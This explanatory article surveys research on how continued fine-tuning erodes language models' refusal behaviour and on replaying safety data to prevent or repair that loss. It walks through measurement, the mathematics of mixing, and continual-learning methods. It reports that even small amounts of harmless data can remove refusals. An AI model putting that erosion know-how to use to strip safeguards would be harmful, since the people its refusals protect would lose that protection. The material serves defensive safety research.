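# Mixing safety data into continued fine-tuning to preserve alignment

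## Why later fine-tuning weakens a model's alignment

Replay means mixing examples of behavior a language model already has into the data for a later round of training, so that the model keeps that behavior while it learns something new. Developers can use it to preserve alignment, the model's trained habit of being helpful, refusing harmful requests and following its developer's intended values. Further training tends to weaken this habit, often even when the new data contains nothing objectionable. For example, if a bank trains a chat model on its own customer-service transcripts, the model may learn about the bank's products but also start answering questions it used to decline, such as how to forge a check.

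### Pretraining, alignment and a third round

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the weights, the model's billions of internal numbers, to make each correct token slightly more probable. The model learns about chemistry, law and cooking, as well as poisons and fraud, but pretraining gives it no consistent tendency to withhold any of this information.

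Post-training adds that tendency. Developers first train the model on demonstrations of good answers, including refusals. They then usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods for this second step. The result is an aligned model, the kind that companies release with "Chat" or "Instruct" in its name.

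Then somebody trains it again. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune their models or planned to. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same without asking. The examples that carry the new skill are the task data, and the usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a given response to a given prompt. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

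$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of the target response, and N is the number of tokens in that response. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to every token of the target response.

Most of the trouble is already visible in that formula. If the task data contains no harmful requests, no term in the sum depends on how the model handles one. The weights that produce refusals also help produce everything else, so they move along with the rest, and nothing in the loss pulls them back. Alignment erosion is the name for the resulting loss of aligned behavior, whether or not the new data is harmful. (Why refusal gives way so much sooner than general knowledge does is a separate question, about where in the network refusal sits.)

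How much fine-tuning can change the weights depends on the method. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for each layer it adapts, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to that layer's frozen matrix. For a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 LoRA update has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than one percent of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries. Most people use LoRA because it needs fewer computing resources, but restricting the update in this way also affects safety.

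### Measuring what is lost

Researchers usually measure erosion by sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. That share is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge marks the response to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

where H is the set of harmful requests and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The word "attack" is a little misleading, since in most of these tests the request is a plain question with no trick in it.

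The judge is the weak part of measuring attack success rate (ASR). The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases, so they count a refusal in unusual words as a success for the attacker. Others are language models that either grade the response against a written policy or are specially trained as safety classifiers. These judges do not all measure the same thing. If a model responds to a question about drugs with general warnings and a helpline number, it has failed to refuse, but its answer is safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained on multiple-choice science questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and that the safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe. ASR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.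 A low ASR is also not enough by itself, because a model that refuses everything scores zero.

### The evidence for erosion

Fine-tuning on harmful data breaks alignment quickly, and can even cause emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broad bad behavior from a narrow set of bad examples. More surprisingly, harmless data can weaken alignment too. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this effect. Its test set has 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and only 5s counted as harmful. After one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another harmless collection, raised the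 share somewhat less for both models.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the ASR and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | ASR before | ASR after 100 | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
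|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, full | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Fine-tuning a Llama model on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from about one in sixteen to three in four. This took only 25 weight updates, using batches of 20 examples and five passes through the data.

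The MMLU columns deserve as much attention as the ASR. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited compared with the loss of safety, which seems fair for Qwen after 100 examples. For Llama, though, 100 examples of ordinary instruction-following lowered the MMLU score by more than 13 points, and 5,000 brought it close to chance. Few people would deploy the 5,000-example model, so its ASR of 71.2% mostly describes a broken model. The LoRA models look closer to what a practitioner would ship. Their results are milder at first, but Llama's ASR then reaches 44.8% with almost no loss of general knowledge.

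Small LoRA runs can still be unsafe, despite the 2.4% result. Guo and colleagues gave two other copies of the Llama model extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000, which brought both to an ASR of 0%. Fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA raised the ASR to 24.5% for the first copy and 11.0% for the second. Full fine-tuning raised it to 85.7% and 59.6%, so even extensive refusal training beforehand gave limited protection. A copy aligned with DPO went from 0% to 67.0%.

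The loss of safety after fine-tuning on Alpaca does not seem to come only from a few odd examples, and careful selection of task data only partly prevents it. Two published selection methods were each used to pick the 100 examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. After fine-tuning on these examples, the original Llama model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.7% under one method and 66.7% under the other, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

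### What makes it better or worse

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has a large effect on how much fine-tuning weakens alignment. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate widened the gap in attack success rate (ASR) between the original and fine-tuned models for all three models and most of the tasks. It also generally produced better task accuracy, so a user who chooses the learning rate by accuracy alone will tend to pick one that weakens alignment more.

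How safe a model was before fine-tuning also mattered. On DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had an attack success rate of 65.5% before any fine-tuning, against 12.75% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower rate, where damage to a safer model might have gone unnoticed.

The effect of the task is harder to predict, even from the content of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained models at the higher rate without safety data and averaged ASR over three sets of harmful requests. Llama3's ASR ranged from 14.0% after training on translation to 31.0% after GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For Qwen2.5, GSM8K gave the lowest ASR of the seven tasks, 15.6%, while a harder set of math problems gave the highest, 21.1%. A ranking of tasks from safe to dangerous on one model evidently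 does not carry over to another.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the model's own. Training on these did far less harm than training on the original answers, though the procedure was otherwise identical. The damage seems to come from how far the training answers pull the model from what it would have said.

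### How general the problem is

Some researchers think the problem is largely due to careless training. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and related settings well, with no loss in the quality of its ordinary answers. Training on Orca, another instruction dataset, left the ASR at or near zero without any such care. These results weaken the case for the more alarming figures, some of which come from aggressive training settings, but careful tuning does not eliminate the problem. The same tuning left Qwen2.5-3B at 13.3% and Phi-3 at 18.3% on a standard set of harmful requests, and when the requests were disguised as jailbreaks, the well-tuned Llama model still complied with 48.9% of them.

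Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found mixed results, using a different method. They trained four models with LoRA on several harmless datasets and judged each run by its task accuracy where the answers could be checked. Harmful responses generally increased during the first two passes over the data and then declined. In the most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, the rate of harmful responses rose slightly, from 5.1% to 6.9%. Qwen-3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar counterexample, a small Llama model whose refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after ordinary LoRA training on harmless data.

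Fraser and colleagues also used LoRA, but found that harmfulness stayed high or kept climbing over five passes. Part of the disagreement is probably due to measurement. Fraser and colleagues counted a response as harmful when it complied with the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted responses that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compliance rose over training while harmfulness fell. Chance also plays a part. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues saw, two runs that differed only in their random seed scored 0.73 and 0.82.

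The average effect looks smaller outside the laboratory. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the aligned original. One of the eight was the version from before alignment, and without it the average drop is about 3 points. The fine-tuned Qwen models showed no average drop. But the fine-tuned Llama versions ranged from 14 points worse to 6 points better, so someone deploying one of them can't rely on the average.

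Later fine-tuning often weakens alignment, but not always, and it is hard to predict how much a given run will weaken it. This is a reason to test every fine-tuned model and to use a remedy that does not require predicting which runs will go wrong.

### Prevention and restoration

One such remedy is replay, in which the trainer adds safety examples to the task data. Each example pairs a prompt with a response that shows the behavior to be kept, which may be a refusal, a safe answer, or a helpful answer to a harmless request. The loss then depends partly on how the model treats harmful requests, so an update that weakens refusal raises the loss. Alternatively, a penalty can keep the weights near those of the original model during training, or merging the new weights with the original ones can repair the model afterwards.

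Safety examples can be mixed in during fine-tuning to keep it from weakening alignment, or used in a short extra round of training afterward to restore what was lost. Guo and colleagues took the second approach. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples had broken their models' refusals, 50 safety examples were enough to bring the refusals back.

The choice between preventing the loss of alignment and restoring it afterward often depends on who holds the model. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add safety examples to every customer's job. An organization that downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model, the situation Han and Takahashi studied, can only restore alignment. Restoration also depends on someone noticing the damage, and somebody might use the weakened model before it is restored.

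When safety examples are used for prevention, they are mixed with task data that may outnumber them a hundred to one, and both sets of examples change the same weights throughout training. In restoration, the model trains on the safety examples alone after the task data, so a small number can have a large effect. The fact that 50 examples repaired a model after 5,000 Alpaca examples is therefore no evidence that 50 mixed in from the start would have protected it. The risk in restoration is that the extra round of training will damage the new skill. Guo and colleagues checked general benchmarks before and after the repair and found most of them steady, though one reading-comprehension score fell by more than 10 points. They did not measure how much of the Alpaca training survived.

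## How training on a mixture of task and safety data works

In the simplest form of replay, the trainer shuffles the safety examples into the task data and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The training code stays the same, but the loss now averages over two kinds of example. If the mixing ratio r is the share of safety examples in the whole set, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = (1-r)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + r\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

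where the two terms on the right use the average loss over the task examples and over the safety examples. Dividing by 1 − r leaves the minimum where it was and gives a more convenient form, which Fang, Zhou and Chen use in *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for replaying data that the model itself generates:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

λ is the weight of the safety loss relative to the task loss. With 10,000 training examples and r = 0.1, the set has 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 task examples, so λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Lowering the average safety loss by 1 then reduces the combined loss as much as lowering the average task loss by 0.11.

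This arithmetic holds only if every example counts equally. Some training code averages over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long responses more weight. If the refusals are 30 tokens long and the task answers are 300, the same 1,000 safety examples give a λ of about 0.011, a tenth of the nominal value.

### What a mixed batch does to the weights

Training proceeds in small batches. For each batch the optimizer computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. With r = 0.1 and batches of 20, a batch has two safety examples on average, though about 12% of batches have none. Write g_task and g_safe for the gradients of the two average losses and η for the learning rate. The average update is then

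$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,(g_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,g_{\text{safe}})$$

and, for a small step, the safety loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\big(g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2\big)$$

The second term in the bracket comes from the safety examples and can only lower the safety loss. The first term depends on the angle between the gradients. If they point in broadly the same direction, training on the task also lowers the safety loss. If they are at right angles, training on the task has no first-order effect on the safety loss. If they point in broadly opposite directions, training on the task pushes the safety loss up, and the loss rises overall when this effect is larger than that of the safety examples. For gradients of equal length, that happens when the cosine of the angle between them is below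 −λ, which is −0.11 in the example.

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this cosine for task data with different shares of harmful examples. It was 0.02 when none were harmful, −0.09 when half were and −0.16 when all were. By the rule above, r = 0.1 would be just about enough to counteract data that was half harmful.

In practice the gradients are unlikely to be equally long, at least at the start. An aligned model already gives its safety examples high probability, so g_safe is short and the safety examples barely affect the first updates. As training on the task data moves the weights away from their starting values, the safety loss rises and g_safe lengthens, which strengthens the correction. Training settles where g_task and λg_safe cancel. A larger λ stops the drift sooner. How much this hurts task performance depends on whether some nearby setting of the weights gives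 low loss on both kinds of data.

Training on harmless task data can weaken refusals even though the cosine of 0.02 indicates almost no conflict with safety. Part of the reason is that the gradient of the safety loss is close to zero near a minimum, so its direction means little. A large enough move in almost any direction will raise the loss, by an amount that depends on the curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that even if updates start at right angles to the safety-critical directions, the curvature of the task loss can bend the path into them. Under its assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Guo and colleagues also conclude, from experiments with low-conflict Alpaca examples, that conflicting gradients are sufficient but not necessary to break safety.

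Measurements of how often task and safety training conflict do not all agree. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, found conflict in a large fraction of steps when they trained a Llama model on SST-2, a harmless sentiment-classification task. But their safety loss also trains the model to refuse with its main safety neurons switched off, which is harder and may conflict with the task more often.

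### Converting between ratios

Many papers state the amount of safety data relative to the task data alone. If the number of safety examples is a times the number of task examples, then λ = a and r = a/(1 + a). For example, "5% added data" means r = 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. A task-to-safety ratio of "100 to 1" means r = 1/101, or just under 1%.

| Amount as stated | Task examples | Safety examples | r | λ |
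|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1, total fixed at 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 10% added data | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.10 |
| 5% added data | 10,000 | 500 | 4.8% | 0.05 |
| 3% added data | 10,000 | 300 | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| 100 to 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |

The differences between conventions are small at these levels but grow with the proportion of safety data, so that "100% added data" is r = 50%. It also matters whether the safety examples replace task examples or are added to them. Fang and colleagues hold the total fixed, so a higher r leaves less task data, and that alone could lower task accuracy. Adding safety examples keeps all the task data but makes training longer.

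Neither r nor λ determines the number of different safety examples. A trainer can repeat 100 safety examples often enough to fill half of every batch. λ is then 1, but the model still trains on only 100 different safety prompts.

### When the model sees the safety examples

Uniform shuffling makes the composition of each batch random. With 100 task examples for every safety example and batches of 20, about 82% of batches contain no safety examples, so the model takes several steps on task data alone between batches that include one. The trainer can avoid this by drawing a separate safety batch at every step and adding its gradient, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, to the task gradient. Yi and colleagues do this with 100 safety examples and a weight of 1, and also remove any part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. The separate safety batch requires an extra pass through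 the model at each step.

An older alternative is to alternate. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, first tried training for a number of steps on safety data, then for a number on task data, and repeating the cycle. They used a Llama-2-7B model and task data that was 10% harmful, and scored the share of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flagged. With no safety steps the score was 51.6%. An even split, 500 steps of each, brought it down to 46.0%, but with 100 safety steps to 900 task steps it was 48.4%. In the long task phases the weights moved too far from where the safety phase had left them. Lisa therefore adds a penalty to each phase:

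$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{phase}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{last}}\rVert^2$$

Here L_phase is the safety loss or the task loss, θ_last is the weights at the end of the previous phase, and ρ sets how strongly training pulls the weights back towards θ_last.

The pull seems to matter more than the rehearsal. Averaged over task data from clean to 30% harmful, alternation alone scored 46.1% and Lisa 39.6%, both with about 95% task accuracy. The pull alone, without any safety data, scored 32.5%, but accuracy fell to 87.0%. On clean data, Lisa did no better than ordinary fine-tuning (34.9% against 34.6%), but this is a weak test because the clean data had hardly damaged the model.

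### Letting the weight adapt

All these schedules require choosing λ, or a split of steps, before training starts. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the mixture during training. It first trains a specialist model on each dataset. While training the combined model, it compares the model's loss on each example with the loss of that dataset's specialist, and shifts weight towards the dataset where the combined model is furthest behind. Once the combined model matches the specialist on an example, that example stops contributing.

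Training can shift the mixture by reweighting, which changes how much each dataset's loss counts, or by resampling, which changes how often it draws from each dataset. The choice can affect safety. In a test with eleven datasets, one of them safety data, reweighting drew equally from all eleven, so each pass included only about 1,136 safety examples. Reweighting reached at most 90% on a toxicity test, while resampling came close to 100%.

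On a mixture of helpfulness and safety data, resampling averaged 53.8% over three benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for sampling the two datasets equally and 49.4% for pooling them. All three methods scored almost 100% on toxicity, so the gain was in helpfulness. Corrado and colleagues tested only DPO, and training the specialists doubles the number of updates.

Replay has a cheaper point of comparison, since the aligned model itself shows what the safety loss should be. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) turns this into a constraint:

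$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_0) + \epsilon$$

where θ_0 is the aligned weights and ε the rise in safety loss that the developer will tolerate. The weight on safety can then be zero while the task does no harm and grow when it does.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, enforce a similar limit, τ, one step at a time. After each task update they measure the loss ℓ on a safety example. If it is at or below τ they go on to the next task batch. Otherwise they move the weights against the safety gradient, multiplied by

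$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{\ell - \tau}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2},\; \eta_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

The fraction is the smallest step that would bring the loss back to τ if the loss were linear. The cap η_safe keeps one unusual example from moving the weights too far.

One comparison of several schedules used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on grade-school math with harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over four kinds of harmful data.

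| Method | ASR (%) | Math accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0 | 77.7 | – |
| No safety examples | 87.9 | 86.8 | 253 |
| Uniform shuffling, 3% added | 73.6 | 86.3 | 260 |
| Lisa | 19.1 | 78.5 | 278 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 | 85.7 | 391 |
| SPARD, random safety examples | 15.9 | 85.1 | – |
| SPARD, selected safety examples | 9.5 | 85.8 | 274 |

Lisa's ASR and accuracy are both almost the same as the untouched model's, so it stayed safe largely by not learning the task. SPARD did well even with random safety examples, so some of its success comes from its schedule. Uniform shuffling did poorly when the harmful examples outnumbered the safety examples by more than three to one and taught the opposite behavior. With harmless task data, the safety examples would have less to counteract. The ranking also varies by model. For example, SafeGrad's ASR was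 71.8% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

A limit on the average safety loss can still allow serious failures on some examples. Suppose the loss on 950 of 1,000 safety examples stays the same and the loss on the other 50 rises by 2, which makes the safe response about seven times less likely. The average rises by only 0.1. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) therefore limits the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a threshold. At each step, its method computes the smallest correction to the task update that keeps the model within this limit, and makes no correction if the update already does so.

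Gradient methods can't work with a yes-or-no count, so training uses an upper bound on the count that is smooth enough for them. In the main experiments, which set the threshold at 0.1 and the tolerated share at 5%, this means the average rise must stay below 0.005, and improvements on some examples cannot offset deterioration on others. This is much stricter than limiting an ordinary average, but it gives no extra weight to the worst cases.

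Entesari and Fazlyab's method lowered accuracy far more on math than on sentiment classification. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B on data that was half harmful, and on both tasks the method kept the share of harmful responses at about the aligned model's 35%. Accuracy on sentiment classification was 95.7% with the method and 97.3% without protection. On math, it was 26.7% with the method and 63.3% without. The method also roughly doubles the time per step, and its guarantee holds only for exact gradients, which small batches do not provide.

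### A bound on the loss of safety

How much safety can a given λ guarantee? Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved an upper bound. They define the safety gap as

$$G_s = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s,\,y\sim\mu_s}\big[\log\mu_s(y\mid x) - \log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where D_s is the distribution of prompts in the original alignment data, μ_s the distribution of the responses it teaches, and P_θ′ the fine-tuned model. The gap is zero when the model reproduces those responses perfectly. Developers rarely publish their alignment data, so the trainer uses substitute prompts from a distribution D̂. Fang and colleagues pair these with responses from the aligned model, P_θ, for which the bound becomes

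$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\big(\mathrm{TV}(\hat D, D_s)\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}_{D_s}\mathrm{TV}(\mu_s, P_\theta)\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}_{D_s}\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s\,\Vert\,P_\theta)\big)$$

The O means "at most a constant times". Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. KL divergence is the average extra loss from using one distribution to predict samples from the other.

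The 1/λ term shrinks as safety data gets more weight. It is 99 at r = 0.01, 19 at r = 0.05 and 9 at r = 0.1. The second term is the mismatch between the substitute prompts and the originals, and would be large if, for example, the substitutes covered only weapons. The last two terms measure how far the substitute responses differ from the original ones. Increasing λ does not reduce any of these three mismatch terms, so giving more weight to poor safety data does not make up for its faults.

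The first term of the bound has a short proof. Suppose some setting of the weights reproduces the substitute safety data exactly. The fine-tuned model minimizes the joint loss, so its joint loss is no higher than that of the model with those weights. If its safety loss is higher, the excess multiplied by λ is therefore at most the amount by which its task loss is lower. If no log-probability exceeds C in absolute value, the two task losses differ by at most 2C, so the excess safety loss is at most 2C/λ.

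That number is too large to use as a forecast. C applies to whole responses, so a 100-token response with an average probability of about 37% per token makes C 100. At r = 0.1 the first term would then be 1,800, far above any loss a working model would have.

The theorem also relies on the idealized assumptions that the model can represent each data distribution exactly and that training finds the true minimum of the joint loss. In practice, most fine-tuning stops after a few passes. The proof does not use the starting weights, so the bound is the same for a model that was never aligned. The theorem describes distributions rather than samples, so a trainer cannot use it to determine whether 100 different safety examples are enough. A small gap on the original alignment prompts also does not guarantee that the model will refuse a jailbreak that resembles none of them.

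A companion theorem bounds the loss of task skill. The bound grows with λ, but it includes only prompts that could appear in both the safety data and the task data, and only to the extent that the responses in the two sets differ. If no prompt could appear in both, the bound is zero and replay does not reduce task skill. This result assumes that the model can treat every prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights handle both kinds of prompt, and a small LoRA update may not have enough capacity to fit both.

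Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, and the results moved in the predicted directions. Substitute data with answers from GPT-4, which also produced the original answers, left a smaller gap than the same prompts with answers from an older model. But their "alignment" data was Orca, a general instruction dataset, so the experiment measured how well the model retained ordinary answers, not refusals.

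The bound falls steadily as λ rises, but measured harm does not always fall with it. Fang and colleagues saw harmful responses increase again as r approached 0.3, and Zhang and colleagues found that a larger share of safety data sometimes raised the ASR. Neither result contradicts the theorem, since an upper bound can fall while the quantity it limits rises, but a trainer cannot use the bound to choose r.

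## Rehearsal methods taken from continual learning

Mixing old examples into new training data comes from continual learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to train one network on a series of tasks without losing performance on the earlier ones. Researchers first developed most of its methods on small networks that classified pictures of digits or animals, and have since tried several of them on safety data, with mixed success.

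### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a one until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that include a two. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the share of correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% by the tenth, and to zero by the fifteenth. Because people forget more gradually, McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference.

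Old and new knowledge share a single set of weights, which causes both forgetting and alignment erosion. But a wrong answer does not always mean that the old knowledge is gone. French describes experiments in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old items very quickly, and later experiments in which the forgetting was more severe. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 50 examples, so the loss of those refusals looks like the milder kind of forgetting.

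McCloskey and Cohen's networks forgot catastrophically when trained on the two sets one after the other, but not when trained on both together. This suggests continuing to train on some of the old items while adding the new ones, a method Anthony Robins studied in 1995 under the name rehearsal. Robins also proposed pseudorehearsal for cases where the old items are no longer available. Before the new training starts, the trainer feeds the network random inputs, records its outputs, and adds these input-output pairs to the new training data. The pairs are meaningless as facts, but training on them preserves the network's existing responses.

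### A replay buffer

Continual learning usually assumes that examples arrive in a stream and that the learner can keep only a few of them. It stores these in a replay buffer, and at each step the network trains on a batch of new examples together with a batch from the buffer. The learner needs a rule for choosing which examples to keep that doesn't depend on knowing how long the stream will be.

Reservoir sampling is the standard rule. The first M examples fill the buffer's M slots. When example number n arrives, the algorithm draws a random whole number j from 1 to n. If j is at most M, the new example replaces the one in slot j, and otherwise the algorithm discards it. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer. The newest one enters with probability M/n by construction. An older one was there before with probability M/(n − 1), and the newcomer displaces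 it with probability 1/n, so it remains with probability

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n}$$

Fairly small buffers can work well. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained reinforcement-learning agents on a sequence of tasks lasting 900 million frames. The agents performed about equally well with buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames, and forgot only slightly more with a buffer of 5 million.

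A uniform sample can miss rare cases, however. If a trainer draws 250 safety examples at random from 10,000, and 20 of those 10,000 concern an unusual kind of harm, the buffer has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 20. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) notes that giving every class equal space matters most when the memory is tiny. The network may also overfit to a small buffer, since it trains on the same examples repeatedly.

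### Using old examples as a constraint

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, a method that tries to avoid that overfitting by using the stored examples only to check each update, not to train on them. GEM computes the gradient of the new task's loss and, from the stored examples, the gradient of each old task's loss. If the new gradient makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with any old one, the update would raise that old task's loss. GEM then solves a small optimization problem at every step to replace the new gradient with the closest vector that has no such conflict.

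The checks become slow as tasks and stored examples accumulate. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced them with a single check against the average gradient of a random batch from the whole memory. With safety data as the memory, the rule is to leave the task gradient alone when g_task · g_safe is zero or positive, and otherwise to use

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

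Take a model with only two weights, and suppose that g_task = (2, −3) and g_safe = (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so they conflict. The squared length of g_safe is 2, and the formula gives

$$\tilde g = (2,-3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1) = (2.5,\,-2.5)$$

which is at right angles to g_safe. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original update would have lowered the task loss by about 1.3 and raised the safety loss by about 0.1. The projected update lowers the task loss by about 1.25 and leaves the safety loss where it was, to a first approximation. Protection costs about 4% of the step's progress on the task.

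Averaging the safety gradient can hide conflicts between groups of safety examples. Suppose the safety gradient (1, 1) is the mean of (2, 0), from examples about weapons, and (0, 2), from examples about privacy. A-GEM's update then lowers the loss on weapons by 0.5 and raises the loss on privacy by 0.5. With a separate constraint for each group, GEM's update would be (2, 0), which raises neither loss but lowers the task loss by only 0.4. Chaudhry and colleagues similarly describe GEM as better in the worst case and A-GEM as better on average.

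Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared GEM with ordinary sequential training on a standard test of 20 tasks, each using images of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Average accuracy was 86% for GEM and 53% for ordinary training. Raising the number of passes over each task's data to five increased GEM's accuracy to 89% and reduced that of ordinary training to 43%.

Both methods block updates that would raise the loss on the stored examples, but they never deliberately lower it. This matters for alignment because their check for such updates is only a first-order approximation, and in A-GEM it covers only the batch drawn at that step, so small errors can build up uncorrected. SafeGrad compensates by adding the safety gradient after the same projection.

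### Storing scores as well as text

A refusal stored as text records only one of the responses the aligned model might have given. Suppose the model starts its answer to a question about pipe bombs with "I" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. If the stored refusal starts with "I", ordinary replay pushes the probability of "I" towards 100%.

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed keeping the network's logits as well, the raw scores it gives to every possible output before converting them to probabilities. Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), trains the network to reproduce those scores:

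$$L_{\text{DER}}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\big]$$

B is the buffer, z the stored logits for input x, and h_θ(x) the network's current logits. A language model has one set of logits for each token of the stored response. If the stored logits come from the aligned model, the second term and its gradient are zero when fine-tuning starts. They grow only as the model drifts, and the gradient pulls the model back towards its original distribution over answers rather than towards one particular wording. A variant called DER++ adds the ordinary loss on the stored answers.

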